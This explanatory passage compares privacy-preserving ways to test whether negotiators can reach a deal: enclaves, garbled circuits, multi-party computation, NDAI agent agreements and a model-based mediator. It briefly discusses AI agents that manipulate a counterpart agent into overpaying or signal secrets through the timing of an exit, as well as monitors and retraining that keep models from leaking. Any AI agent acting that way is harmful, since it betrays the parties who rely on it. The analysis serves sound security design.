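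### A comparison program in an enclave

Brofman said that encryption kept the figures secret even from Cybersettle's own staff, but customers had to take his word for it. If the comparison runs in an enclave, the parties can check the program themselves. Its rule is a single line, b ≥ s, so each party can read all of it before verifying the attestation. The program also runs at close to the processor's normal speed, according to *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023).

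A comparison program can avoid leaking information through its timing or memory use by going through every digit of both numbers, regardless of their values. Limiting the number of runs is harder. Li and colleagues describe attacks in which the machine's owner resets an enclave to an earlier state, for example to get more guesses at a password. An owner working with the seller might use the same kind of attack to rerun the comparison on the buyer's encrypted bid, changing the seller's figure each time. One defence is a public ledger that shows whether the enclave's state is up to date.

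The parties could also give this task to a language model. Shumailov and colleagues introduce their proposal with a version of Yao's millionaires' problem in which Gemma, an open model from Google, receives two whole numbers and may answer only "first" or "second". They use it only to illustrate the idea, and concede that conventional cryptography may be the better choice for small, structured calculations. The one-line program is also a better choice than the model here, because it gives the exact answer almost instantly, while a model may occasionally get it wrong.

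### Comparing two limits with a garbled circuit

Cryptography can also remove the need to trust the chip's manufacturer. Yao's first solution to the millionaires' problem needed a separate entry for every possible fortune, so it was practical only for a small range of amounts. His later method, the garbled circuit, handles large numbers easily and works for any calculation the parties can write as a circuit of simple logical steps.

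Suppose that the buyer's limit b is $100 and the seller's limit s is $80. In binary, b is 1100100 and s is 1010000. The circuit goes through the digits from right to left and keeps a running answer c, which starts at 1, meaning "yes". At each position i,

cᵢ₊₁ = cᵢ if bᵢ = sᵢ, and cᵢ₊₁ = bᵢ otherwise.

So equal digits don't change the answer, and unequal digits set it to the buyer's digit. In the example, the answer changes to "no" at the fifth digit from the right, where the seller has a 1 and the buyer has a 0. It changes back to "yes" at the sixth digit and stays "yes". The parties do this as follows, without showing each other their digits.

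1. For every digit and every running answer, the seller draws two long random strings, called labels. One label stands for 0 and the other for 1, and only the seller knows which is which.

2. Each of the seven positions has three inputs: the buyer's digit, the seller's digit and the running answer so far. They can combine in eight ways. For each combination, the seller works out the new running answer and encrypts its label, using the three input labels as the key. The seller then shuffles the eight rows, so that their order gives nothing away.

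3. The seller sends the buyer the seven shuffled tables, the labels for its own digits and the label for the starting "yes". It adds a hash of each final label, so that the buyer can recognise the answer. The buyer can't read the seller's limit from the labels, since they are random strings.

4. The buyer now needs the labels for its own digits. It can't ask for them openly without revealing b, and the seller can't simply send both labels for each digit, because the buyer could then run the circuit with every possible b and discover s. They use a procedure called oblivious transfer, which lets the buyer obtain one of two labels without the seller learning which. In a simple version, the buyer sends two public keys constructed so that it can know the private key to only one of them. The seller encrypts one label under each key, and the buyer can open only the one it chose.

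5. The buyer holds three labels for the first position, which open exactly one row of the first table. Inside is the label for the next running answer, which helps to open one row of the second table, and so on. After seven tables the buyer has a single label, compares its hash with the two it received, and finds that the answer is "yes".

6. The buyer returns this label to the seller, who recognises it too. The buyer can't report a false answer, because it never obtained the other label.

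With later refinements, the tables for comparing two 32-bit numbers take up about a kilobyte. Each party learns no more than it would from an ideal mediator.

The proof of this assumes that neither the encryption nor the oblivious transfer can be broken in any feasible time. The security of oblivious transfer usually rests on a problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as computing discrete logarithms. The proof also assumes that both parties are semi-honest, meaning that they follow the steps but may study everything they receive. Under these assumptions, someone who knew only b and the answer could fabricate tables and labels that the buyer couldn't tell from real ones. The real ones therefore reveal nothing to the buyer beyond b and the answer, and a similar argument covers the seller.

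A dishonest seller could garble a different circuit, such as one that outputs the first digit of the buyer's limit. In one defence, known as cut-and-choose, the seller prepares many garbled copies and the buyer opens and checks a random selection before using the rest. Li and colleagues mention this technique but note that protection against dishonest parties adds a lot of computation and communication. Cut-and-choose also doesn't stop either party from entering a false limit, or the buyer from learning the answer first and then going silent.

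### Matching lists of acceptable terms

Parties who disagree about several terms could each list the combinations they would accept and look for one that appears on every list. Private set intersection finds these shared entries without revealing the others. Hashing the entries isn't enough to hide them, because a party could hash every possible combination and look for matches.

A simple method for two parties uses a form of encryption in which the order of the keys doesn't matter. Each party encrypts its list with its own secret key and sends it to the other, who encrypts it again. A package on both lists ends up as the same string, and the other entries look random. If the second party shuffles the entries before returning them, the first learns only how many packages they share. Other protocols handle more than two parties or reveal only whether any package matches.

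If all three firms must join, the delay is one to six whole months, and the tester is a government, university or private laboratory, there are 18 possible packages. Firm A's list of acceptable packages has 9 entries, B's has 12 and C's has 4. Two packages are on all three lists, one with a university tester and a one-month delay, the other with a university tester and a two-month delay.

But the entries have to match exactly. If A writes "two months" and C writes "60 days", the protocol won't find a match. Some protocols tolerate misspellings and small differences in format, but Duddu and He point out that even these can't match entries by meaning. In one of their examples, three parties each list two medicines, one that prevents blood clots and one anti-inflammatory painkiller. No drug appears on more than one list, so a conventional protocol would find nothing in common.

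### The Danish sugar-beet auction

Danish farmers used secure multi-party computation in a real market in January 2008. Several thousand of them grew sugar beet for Danisco, the country's only processor, under contracts that fixed how much each could deliver. After the European Union cut its support for the crop, these contracts needed to move to the farms where production was most profitable. In *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*, Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues describe the auction they built to reallocate them.

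Each farmer stated how much he would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices, and the auction had to find the price at which total demand came closest to total supply. *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, in ERCIM News, gives an example in which the closest match is at 199 kroner, where buyers want 2,349 tons and sellers offer about 2,057. Because the bids showed how productive a farm was and how well it was doing, the farmers didn't want Danisco to see the bids while it was renegotiating their contracts. But the auction couldn't go ahead without Danisco, which administered the contracts and held some of them as security for debts that farmers owed it. Hiring a consultancy as a trusted auctioneer would have been very expensive.

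Instead, Danisco, the growers' association and the research project each ran one of three servers. The bidders' computers split every number into three shares. To share the number 80, a computer might pick the random number 17 and add it to 80 once, twice and three times, producing shares of 97, 114 and 131. Any two shares are enough to recover the original number. For example, twice the first share minus the second is 80. The real system used arithmetic modulo a large prime, so a single share reveals nothing about the number.

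To add numbers shared this way, each server adds up the shares it holds, and the results are shares of the total. Comparing two shared numbers is much harder and takes several rounds of messages between the servers, so Bogetoft and colleagues kept the number of comparisons small. The servers compared demand with supply at the price in the middle of the range, discarded the half that couldn't contain the final price, and repeated this about 12 times. The outcomes of the comparisons could be public, because anyone who knows the final price can work them out.

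The auction attracted 1,229 bidders, whose bids contained about 9 million numbers, and about 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands. Bogetoft and colleagues didn't time it, because they thought it wrong to compute anything they hadn't told the participants about. Test runs with random bids on the same three ordinary laptops took less than an hour and a half, even with 3,000 bidders. In a survey of the farmers after they had bid, 78% agreed that keeping their bids confidential was important. The organisers soon ran the auction again. Talviste, of the Estonian company Cybernetica, has since collected other cases in which organisations used multi-party computation on real data.

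The security proof holds only if no two of the servers collude, since any two could together read every bid. Danisco and the growers had opposing interests, which made collusion between them less likely, but the proof also required that neither collude with the researchers. The protocol was only semi-honest, meaning that it was secure only if the parties followed it, and the researchers judged the risk of bidders cheating too small to justify guarding against it.

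Bogetoft and colleagues also considered secure hardware and argued that it differs fundamentally from their three-server design. A hardware box holds all the data in readable form, and somebody has to install, update and back it up. Parties with conflicting interests have to agree on procedures for this work, and the three-server design made most of that discussion unnecessary. Remote attestation answers part of the objection, but the parties still have to agree on who hosts the box and when to update it, and an attacker still has to breach only one machine.

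### Could the parties fill in a form?

It is tempting to conclude that the parties don't need a language model at all. If thousands of farmers could reduce their plans to tables of numbers, three firms with good lawyers could surely do the same. The example of the delay supports this. Each firm only has to state the longest delay, in months, that it would accept with each kind of tester:

| | Government | University | Private |
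|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Smallest entry | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A deal exists if at least one column has no zeros. A protocol can check this from nine small numbers, which takes far less computation than the sugar-beet auction. If C insists on a government tester, its row becomes 2, 0, 0. Every column then contains a zero, so the answer is "no".

The form can also handle most of the complications. If a pact between only two firms counts, each pair fills in its own table, and B, which will join only if both rivals do, enters zeros in the tables for its pairs. Payments between the firms only require checking that the $6 million B would pay to keep the government out covers the $5 million C wants. The firms can also make their delays depend on one another. If each delay can be zero to six whole months and there are three kinds of tester, there are 7³ ×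 3 = 1,029 packages, and each firm can mark the ones it accepts.

However, the number of packages grows quickly with the number of issues. Ten more questions with five possible answers each would turn 1,029 packages into about 10 billion. Instead of lists, the firms could submit rules, such as "no more than two months unless the tester signs a confidentiality agreement", and the protocol could search for a package that satisfies them all. No known search method is fast for every set of rules. An ordinary program often finishes early because it finds an answer or rules out large groups of packages at once. A cryptographic protocol usually can't stop early, because its running time would reveal something about the rules, so it has to allow for the worst case every time.

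Someone also has to write the form, and its categories may not fit what the parties care about. A public university laboratory that runs on ministry grants could belong in either of two columns. If B cares about the difference, it can ask for a fourth column, but its rivals would learn something about its position from the request. The firms would have to anticipate every such distinction before the confidential part of the negotiation begins. B could explain the distinction privately in a written submission.

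A form also can't produce an option that nobody has thought of. For example, the firms might find no delay that suits all three but be happy to launch on time and give a university laboratory access to their products for the first two months. If the form only asks about delays, the protocol correctly returns "no" and the firms miss the deal. If the deal function allows packages outside a fixed list, a language model given the firms' reasons for wanting a delay might find this alternative, though it could also miss it.

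So the objection holds for many negotiations, including most disputes about money and any with few, familiar issues. The model is useful where the parties can't agree on categories in advance, or would give away too much by discussing them. Even then, they may be able to use a model for the wording and a conventional program for the comparison.

### Running the model under cryptography

A language model is a long calculation, so in principle the parties could run it as a multi-party computation and wouldn't need to trust any hardware. The obstacle is the model's size. LLaMA-7B, a fairly small model that Meta released in 2023, performs about 7 billion multiplications to produce one token, which is a word or piece of a word. It also applies curved functions such as exponentials to hundreds of thousands of values. Like the comparisons in the sugar-beet auction, these operations take far more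 work on shared data than addition does.

Duddu and He collect the costs that other researchers have reported:

- PUMA runs LLaMA-7B under multi-party computation at about 0.0033 tokens per second, or five minutes per token.
- BumbleBee, a two-party system, takes about eight minutes per token for the same model on ordinary processors.
- THOR computes directly on encrypted data with a graphics processor. It needs about ten minutes to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a much smaller model that analyses text but doesn't write it.

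The computers also exchange a lot of data, about 285 gigabytes in a system called Iron and 60 gigabytes in another called BOLT. The figures come from different machines and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

Even a one-word answer from the mediator could take longer than PUMA's five minutes per token, because the model also has to read the submissions, and longer submissions require more computation. Current models usually do better on hard questions if they write out their reasoning first, and at PUMA's speed 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take about three and a half days. By contrast, models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in Duddu and He's enclave answered a question about a short document in two to three seconds, before any checks on the output.

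Cryptographic methods may well become faster. A thousandfold improvement would cut PUMA's time to 0.3 seconds per token, which would be practical for a model of that size, though not for the much larger ones the parties might prefer. As of September 2026, Duddu and He still put the typical time at hundreds of seconds per token. Even a fast, flawless protocol would still return a wrong answer if the model misclassified the university laboratory.

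### The methods compared

Shumailov and colleagues call the guarantees of a model-based mediator heuristic, because nobody can prove that it will interpret ordinary language correctly. The simpler methods avoid this weakness by accepting only inputs that the parties can state exactly.

| Method | What it can handle | What the parties must trust | Type of guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human escrow agent | Two figures and a simple rule | The agent's discretion | A promise | A few minutes of someone's time |
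| Double-blind bidding | Sums of money, over several rounds | The company and its servers | The company's word | An online service for many small claims |
| Comparison program in an enclave | Any rule short enough to program and check | The chip's manufacturer and the hardware | Exact answer; secrecy depends on the hardware | Close to normal computing speed |
| Garbled circuit | Any rule written as a circuit of moderate size | Cryptographic assumptions, and that both sides follow the steps | Mathematical proof | About a kilobyte of tables to compare two 32-bit numbers |
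| Private set intersection | Exact matches between lists | Much the same as for a garbled circuit | Mathematical proof | Grows with the length of the lists |
| Multi-party computation on three servers | Sums and comparisons across many parties | That no two servers collude | Mathematical proof | Under an hour and a half for 3,000 bidders |
| Language model under multi-party computation | Prose | Cryptographic assumptions and the model's judgment | Proof of secrecy, but only test results for the model's judgment | About five minutes per token for LLaMA-7B |
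| Language model in an enclave | Prose | The chip's manufacturer, the hardware and the model's judgment | Secrecy depends on the hardware, correctness on test results | Two to three seconds per answer for a small model |

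## Agents that disclose, bargain and forget inside the enclave

The methods described so far assume that each party already knows what it would accept. But an investor can't name a top price for an invention without knowing what it is, and the inventor can't explain it without the risk that the investor uses it without paying. Some researchers have proposed delegating such deals to agents, which would meet inside an enclave that deletes everything if they fail to agree.

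### Arrow's disclosure paradox

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow described the problem. A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he no longer needs to pay for it. Arrow noted that a buyer who can't look first may go by what such information has been worth on average in the past. According to Schlegel and Sun, if investors pay the average price, inventors with unusually good ideas can end up keeping them to themselves. The average then falls, investors pay less, and the next-best inventors leave too.

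Patents and confidentiality agreements offer only partial protection. Arrow points out that using information productively reveals some of it, and that employees carry it with them when they change jobs. An inventor who relies on a confidentiality agreement has to notice any misuse and prove it in court. Stephenson and colleagues cite Gary Dushnitsky and Myles Shaver's study of 1,600 start-ups, which found that many investments never happen because the founders fear imitation.

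Leppälä (2013) replies in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information* that a buyer can often tell in advance whether information is relevant. For example, a mining company knows that it wants a survey of its own land, but it is unsure whether the surveyor was able to find anything out and will report it honestly. A good reputation can settle those doubts, so the paradox is probably worst for an unknown inventor with an unfamiliar idea.

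### Bargaining without an enclave

Stephenson and colleagues turn the paradox into a small game. An invention is worth ω with the buyer's investment, where ω is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and only the seller knows it. Without the buyer, the seller can realise only a fraction α₀ of that value. The seller chooses how much of the invention to disclose, and ω̂ is the value of the disclosed part. The payoffs are:

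| | Seller gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays price P | P + α₀(ω − ω̂) | ω̂ − P |
| Buyer takes the idea without paying | α₀(ω − ω̂) | ω̂ |

Once the seller has disclosed something, the buyer does better by not paying, whatever the price. The seller expects this and discloses nothing. If ω = 0.5 and α₀ = 0.4, the seller develops the invention alone and gets 0.2. Disclosing half of it would leave the seller with 0.1. The investment that would have created a further 0.3 is never made.

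### The five steps of an NDAI agreement

The proposed remedy is an NDAI agreement, whose name combines "NDA", for non-disclosure agreement, with "AI". It has five steps.

1. The seller learns the value of its invention.
2. Both parties decide whether to send agents into the enclave. If either refuses, they are back in the game above.
3. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent the invention.
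4. Inside the enclave, the seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and they bargain. The buyer's agent offers a price or exits. The seller's agent checks the price against the agreed way of splitting the gains, and accepts or exits.
5. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either exits, or an agreed time runs out, the enclave deletes the session.

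An acceptance here is final, unlike a neutral mediator's "yes", so the parties have no chance to ratify the terms. They receive the agreement without a record of the talks, or nothing if the talks fail.

For the price, Stephenson and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The seller's gain is what it gets beyond α₀ω, and the buyer's gain is everything it gets. Together the gains come to (1 − α₀)ω. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest if they are equal, so each side gains half. The price is therefore

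P = α₀ω + ½(1 − α₀)ω = θω, where θ = (1 + α₀)/2.

In the example, θ is 0.7, so the price is 0.35. The buyer gains 0.15, and the seller gets 0.15 more than the 0.2 it could have made alone. Both gains grow with the amount disclosed, so the seller has an incentive to disclose the whole invention.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that two traders with private values can't always trade efficiently. Their theorem doesn't apply here because the buyer's agent inspects the invention before the bargaining starts, so its value is no longer private. But the model also assumes that α₀ is known. If only the seller knew it, the seller would again have an incentive to exaggerate, for example by claiming that α₀ was 0.6 and asking for 0.40 instead of 0.35.

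The buyer can gain an advantage by limiting its agent's budget, for example to 0.4. A seller whose invention is worth 0.8 should receive 0.56, but it would make only 0.32 alone, so it still does better by accepting 0.4. If every seller reasons this way, the buyer's average gain rises from 0.15 to about 0.21, and no deals are lost. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that sellers could respond by disclosing less, or that the parties could inspect the budget beforehand.

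### What the buyer's agent can find out

The scheme depends on the buyer's agent working out what the invention is worth. Stephenson and colleagues argue that the agent should see the invention itself and not just proofs about it. A zero-knowledge proof lets a seller prove a statement, such as that a machine lifts 10,000 pounds and uses little petrol, without revealing anything else. Both claims could be true of an elephant, and a buyer who expects a forklift might pay for one because they didn't know to ask how much water the machine drinks.

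An agent may still miss information that the seller withholds. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, study markets in which a buyer's model inspects information before the buyer pays for it. In their example, a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. One piece of information raises the estimate to 40%, and a second then lowers it to 20%. A seller who knows both and is paid according to how far the buyer's estimate moves earns more by showing only the first.

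An inventor with one successful test and one failed test is in the same position. Stephenson and colleagues' model excludes this possibility because every extra disclosure in it makes the invention more valuable to the buyer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's remedy is to let the buyer's agent buy more information about what is for sale before it decides. That works if someone else knows about the failed test, but an inventor who has kept the invention secret is usually the only one who does.

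Agents also can't check some claims inside the enclave. An agent can run a new compression program on sample files and measure the result, but it can't carry out a chemical reaction, so it has to rely on the inventor's laboratory notes, which may be false. A payment that depends on later performance would help with both problems, though the parties would then need a way to enforce it after the enclave had closed.

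### How valuable a secret an enclave can protect

An enclave provider might break into its own machines if the secret inside were valuable enough. Stephenson and colleagues therefore propose splitting the secret among several providers so that any k of them, but no fewer, could reconstruct it, much as the Danish auction split each bid among three servers. They then work out when k providers would profit from colluding.

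Suppose each provider's breach has an independent chance p of being detected. The group escapes detection with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and each member then gets an equal share of the secret, ω/k. Otherwise each pays a penalty C. Collusion doesn't pay if

(1 − p)ᵏ × ω/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) × C.

Solving for ω gives the most valuable secret that the arrangement can protect:

Φ = kC(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/(1 − p)ᵏ.

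If p = 0.2 and C = 1, a single provider can be trusted with a secret worth up to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If three providers would have to collude, the limit is 3 × 0.488/0.512, or about 2.86. This is more than eleven times higher because the colluders must share the secret's value and are more likely to get caught.

Stephenson and colleagues estimate a limit of about $1.03 billion for real providers, on assumptions they call somewhat ad hoc. They assume that any three of five providers could reconstruct the secret, that each breach has a 0.5% chance of detection, and that a provider that is caught loses its whole enclave business, worth $7.5 billion. They also assume that larger conspiracies are disproportionately easy to detect. If detections were independent, as in the formula above, the same figures would give only about $340 million.

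The fourth step of the protocol has a more serious weakness. Splitting a secret protects it in storage, but the buyer's agent has to read it, and a model in an ordinary enclave works on readable data. While the agents bargain, one enclave holds the entire invention, so anyone who breaks into that enclave gets all of it, and k is effectively 1. The limit falls from 2.86 to 0.25 in the first example, and to about $38 million with the figures for real providers. Keeping the shares apart throughout would require running the agents under multi-party computation, which takes several minutes per token.

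With a limit of 0.25, the invention worth 0.5 is too valuable to disclose in full. In the model, the seller discloses half of it for a price of 0.175 and develops the rest alone, which brings in another 0.1. Each side gains 0.075, half as much as before. This is possible only if the invention can be divided into parts that are useful separately, which may not be true of a single clever idea.

The formula also assumes that the thief is a provider with a business to lose. A foreign intelligence service wouldn't care about the provider's revenue, so the penalty would do little to deter it.

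### When the agents make mistakes

Stephenson and colleagues also ask how accurate the agents need to be. They treat mistakes by the seller's agent as fairly harmless, because it might disclose less than it has, which makes the deal smaller, but it can't disclose more. They worry more about the buyer's agent, which tries to offer θω but offers θω + e, where the error e is equally likely to be anywhere from −E to E.

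A budget cap limits the buyer's losses by preventing the agent from paying more than θ, the right price for the most valuable possible invention. If θ is 0.6, a buyer without a cap loses money on average once the error E exceeds 0.4. A cap raises that limit to 0.6. The benefit depends heavily on the split. When θ is 0.7, as in the running example, the limit is 0.30 without the cap and 0.36 with it.

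An acceptance threshold protects the seller by making its agent reject any offer below θω. Half of the buyer's agent's errors are negative, so half of all deals fail, even if that agent is never off by more than a cent. Half of the gains from trade are therefore lost in Stephenson and colleagues' model, although they conclude that the threshold and the budget cap preserve most of them. The budget cap only reduces what the buyer overpays in the remaining deals and doesn't recover any that failed.

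A better remedy for small errors is to have the buyer's agent add a small premium to its offers. If θ is 0.7 and errors never exceed 0.02, adding 0.02 to every offer keeps errors from losing any deals and raises the buyer's average gain from about 0.07 to 0.13, close to the 0.15 a perfect agent would get. This doesn't work for large errors. When errors range up to 2θ, Stephenson and colleagues find that a small premium helps only if θ is below one half, and their bargaining rule always puts θ above that.

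In the model, errors are random and unrelated to the invention. Stephenson and colleagues admit that errors may grow with the invention's complexity. The seller also has an interest in causing errors, and might choose an agent that is good at persuading the buyer's agent to overpay.

An agent can also disclose too little. In the theory, the seller's agent discloses everything because the enclave is safe, but a language model's only information about its surroundings is the text it receives. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) found that valid proof of a secure enclave made some models disclose less. They had earlier tested NDAI-style talks in Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances. Models with access to the talks exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances, although Bottazzi and Park had expected more and stronger alliances.

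### Committing to forget

The inventor is protected because the buyer's agent can be made to forget. Game theory usually assumes perfect recall, meaning players remember everything they have seen and done. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) argues that forgetful players will matter more as AI systems handle private information. Schlegel and Sun study what happens when a player can choose to forget.

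Forgetting can be modeled as an imaginary pill added to an ordinary game. Before any of its moves, a player may take the pill to erase chosen memories. Formally, the pill merges some of the player's information sets, which are groups of situations the player can't tell apart. It doesn't change anyone's payoffs, works only once, and erases memories permanently. The player remembers taking it, and the other players see it being taken. They need to see this because a promise to forget changes what they do only if they can believe it.

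One of their stories applies the pill to Arrow's paradox. A spy offers to sell the KGB a list of agents. The KGB pays first, through an intermediary, and holds the spy while it checks the list. If it doesn't want the list, its officers take the pill before the spy returns the money. If it keeps the list, it can make the spy take the pill so that he can't sell the names again. An NDAI agreement works in much the same way, but uses deletion instead of the pill.

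Forgetting can also shorten a stand-off. Suppose a carpet buyer would pay up to $12,000 and the vendor would accept $2,000, leaving $10,000 to share. The buyer offers $4,000 and the vendor asks for $10,000. Each suspects that the other might be too stubborn ever to give in, and each pretends to be. Whoever gives in still gains $2,000, since the buyer would pay $10,000 for a carpet worth $12,000 to him, or the vendor would get $4,000 for one worth $2,000 to him. In equilibrium each is willing to give in at once, so neither can gain more than $2,000 on average by holding out. If truly stubborn people are rare, delay wastes about $6,000 of the $10,000.

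Now suppose the vendor sees the buyer take a pill that keeps him from remembering how long they have been bargaining. The vendor can no longer wear him down by waiting, because the buyer will always think the stand-off has just begun. In the equilibrium that Schlegel and Sun construct, the vendor accepts $4,000 immediately. The buyer gains $8,000, and the vendor gets the same $2,000 as before. Only the buyer takes a pill in this example, and it's less clear who would give in if both took one.

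In another example, forgetting helps one side at the other's expense. A shop sells the same item on two days to a customer whose limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the shop remembers the first day, it charges 0.3, then 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. Customers with limits below 0.6 wait for the second day to avoid the higher price. If the shop forgets, it charges 0.5 on both days. Forgetting raises the shop's average profit from 0.45 to 0.5 but lowers the customer's average gain from 0.325 to 0.25, so the customer loses more than the shop gains. A party told that the other side's agent will forget everything should therefore check which side the forgetting benefits.

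### Whether the secret is really gone

Nobody can prove that they have deleted ordinary data, because they might have kept a copy. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) notes that this is true even of encrypted data, and shows how to make deletion provable by using quantum states, which in general can't be copied. An enclave offers a weaker assurance. Attestation shows that the program inside is written to delete the session, and the hardware is supposed to stop anyone from copying the readable data first. If the hardware fails, someone could still have a copy after the program deletes the session.

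Even with sound hardware, the machine's owner may be able to restore a session. If the program saves encrypted copies of its state to disk in case of a crash, the owner can reset it to an earlier copy, as with the comparison program. As *The Forking Way* (2024) explains, the owner can also clone the enclave by starting a second instance of the same program and giving each instance different inputs. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) examined 72 programs written for Intel's SGX enclaves and found 14 vulnerable to cloning.

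A negotiation program can largely avoid this by never saving its state and creating new encryption keys for each session. A clone would then have different keys and couldn't read the original submissions. However, a crash would end the talks.

The program also has to delete the whole conversation, because removing the obvious secrets isn't enough. In *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), one model shopped on behalf of an invented consumer, and another read the transcript and estimated the most the consumer would pay. Even after the researchers removed every mention of the consumer's job, lifestyle, possessions and finances, the estimates tracked the true limits almost one for one, because the shopping agent's questions and judgments were enough to reveal them.

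### What forgetting cannot undo

Even if the agents forget, the people who sent them remember that the talks took place. Schlegel and Sun give the example of a company that wants to buy a smaller one, and the smaller company's share price jumps as soon as the interest becomes known. They suggest that forgetting would prevent the jump. Forgetting would protect what the negotiators discuss, but the target would already know from the invitation to the talks that a buyer is interested.

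An inventor similarly has to say roughly what the invention does before an investor will send an agent, and that description alone may be valuable. Stephenson and colleagues raise this as an objection to partial proofs, using the example of the Manhattan Project. Rivals who learned that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had worked would have known which approach to pursue, even without technical details. Their own protocol has the same weakness before the enclave starts.

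The outcome also reveals information. In the model, perfect agents reach a deal for every invention that has some value, so a failure suggests that the invention was worthless or that an agent made a mistake. Other investors who hear about the failure may conclude the same, and the inventor can't use a record of the talks to correct them because the enclave has deleted it. If the talks succeed, the buyer learns the invention's value and the price. A buyer who pays 0.35 for something worth 0.5 can work out that the seller could have made only 0.2 alone, and can use this the next time the two negotiate.

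A dishonest buyer can also use the outcome to extract information. Suppose it wants to know whether a new battery contains sodium. It can tell its agent to exit if the battery does and to offer the normal price otherwise. The enclave deletes the session after an exit, as promised, but the buyer still learns that the battery contains sodium, without paying anything. The agent could pass on more by choosing when to exit, for example after one minute for sodium and two for magnesium. Announcing every result at a fixed time would remove the timing signal. To stop the agent from signaling through the exit itself, the parties would have to inspect each other's instructions or agree on a single set, as they would for a neutral mediator.

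## One neutral model that reads every party's position

When a neutral model mediates, the parties have no private agents to inspect, but they all depend on the same model. In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues described what such a model and its surroundings would need, and called the combination a trusted capable model environment. In September 2026, Duddu and He reported a working system of this kind for three simpler tasks, none of them a negotiation.

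### Three requirements

As in any multi-party computation, the parties want to know

y = F(x₁, …, xₙ)

where x₁, …, xₙ are their private inputs and F is the function they have agreed on. In the scheme that Shumailov and colleagues propose, a model computes F, and it has to meet three requirements.

The model must be stateless, which means it retains nothing from one session to the next. Otherwise a later user might extract an earlier user's secrets, or the model might treat a party differently because of something it submitted before. If firm B admits during failed talks in March that it could wait six months, that admission must not influence a new session in June.

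The parties control the flow of information explicitly. They fix in advance what may enter, what may leave and what happens in between, and they can verify that the system follows these rules. The model receives only what the parties submit, which protects them but also prevents it from looking up whether a particular university laboratory depends on government money. If the firms want the model to use that information, one of them has to supply it or they have to put it in the prompt.

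The model must compute F accurately enough to satisfy the parties, and it must have no hidden biases or backdoors. Shumailov and colleagues assume someone has vetted it beforehand.

They illustrate the idea with a model built directly into a chip. The parties X-ray the chip and check it against its blueprints. Its memory loses everything when they cut the power, a metal cage blocks radio signals, and it can only answer with a number from 1 to 10. This setup would largely meet the first two requirements, but its answer could still be wrong. In early 2025, Shumailov and colleagues considered all three requirements only partly achievable.

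The parties could also let the mediator choose some of the questions it runs. For example, if it finds that all three firms can't agree, it might check whether any two of them could. The firms then wouldn't have to list every question beforehand, but each extra answer would reveal more about their positions.

### Research groups that may be competing

The published use most similar to a deal-or-no-deal mediator is the earlier example of research groups checking whether their projects overlap. Senior researchers used to settle this by talking to one another, but machine learning is now so large that they don't all know each other. An overlap can harm students, who may need a publication to graduate.

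Shumailov and colleagues chose the example because it is hard to express as a conventional protocol. Groups describe their work in free text, at different levels of detail. One might list "making language models forget training data" and another "removing copyrighted novels from a trained model". Private set intersection would find no match because the wording differs, even though a researcher in the field would suspect a clash. In the proposed system, the models exchange messages until they reach a shared answer or stop without one.

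The system can also give up, but the filter permits only "true" or "false". If it reports a failure as "false", the groups may wrongly conclude that they aren't competing. Likewise, if a mediator reports a failure as "no", the parties may miss a deal. Reporting failures separately would be more honest, but it would also reveal to the parties that their positions were close enough to be hard to judge.

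A single answer is also less useful when many groups take part. If there are five groups and the answer is "true", any of ten pairs could be competing. The groups then have to compare notes openly or test the pairs one by one, which reveals much more than the answer did.

In one respect, the mediator's job is harder than spotting a clash, which only requires comparing descriptions. To find a deal for the three firms, the model has to work out what each would accept, then find a combination of tester and delay that satisfies them all. It might understand every sentence and still miss the option of the university tester with a two-month delay.

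### Why the guarantees are heuristic

To prove a cryptographic protocol correct, someone must be able to write down the function it should compute and show that its output matches that function for every possible input. Shumailov and colleagues argue that a request in ordinary language may not define one mathematical function, so nobody can fully prove that the model computes it correctly. For a mediator, such a proof would have to rule out both false deals and missed deals.

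For example, "in competition" could mean that two groups use the same method, or that a paper by one would make the other's unpublishable. The two groups working on forgetting might be competing only in the second sense. A more capable model couldn't determine whether they are "in competition", because the question is ambiguous.

This problem differs from ordinary mistakes, which better models can reduce. For example, Shumailov and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, was right only 35% of the time on a graph-coloring puzzle, even though the puzzle has an exact answer.

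Negotiators are in a somewhat better position than the research groups. Once it is clear which packages each party would accept, the deal function gives an exact answer. The uncertainty is in working out those packages from a party's paragraphs, and the party can usually settle that itself. B, for example, could say whether it would accept the university laboratory, although B may never have considered that laboratory and so not know yet. The parties can therefore avoid some of the ambiguity by asking whether there is a package that each of them would sign, instead of whether their positions are "broadly compatible".

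Without a proof, the parties have to rely on tests, which cover only the kinds of cases that someone thought to include.

### How Duddu and He keep secrets out of the answer

Duddu and He let the model reply in free text, which makes leaks much harder to prevent. In one example, a party submits a passage on the history of English and marks the names Tyne, Mercia and Early West Saxon as secret. Another party may ask in which century the Vikings conquered the region, and the model should answer "the ninth century" without revealing any of the names.

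To keep marked items out of the answers, Duddu and He add three defenses.

1. They retrain the model to withhold marked items, using a method called latent adversarial training.
2. A second model, the monitor, checks each answer for marked items, including paraphrases and indirect descriptions. If the monitor's verdict is unreadable, the system treats the answer as a leak.
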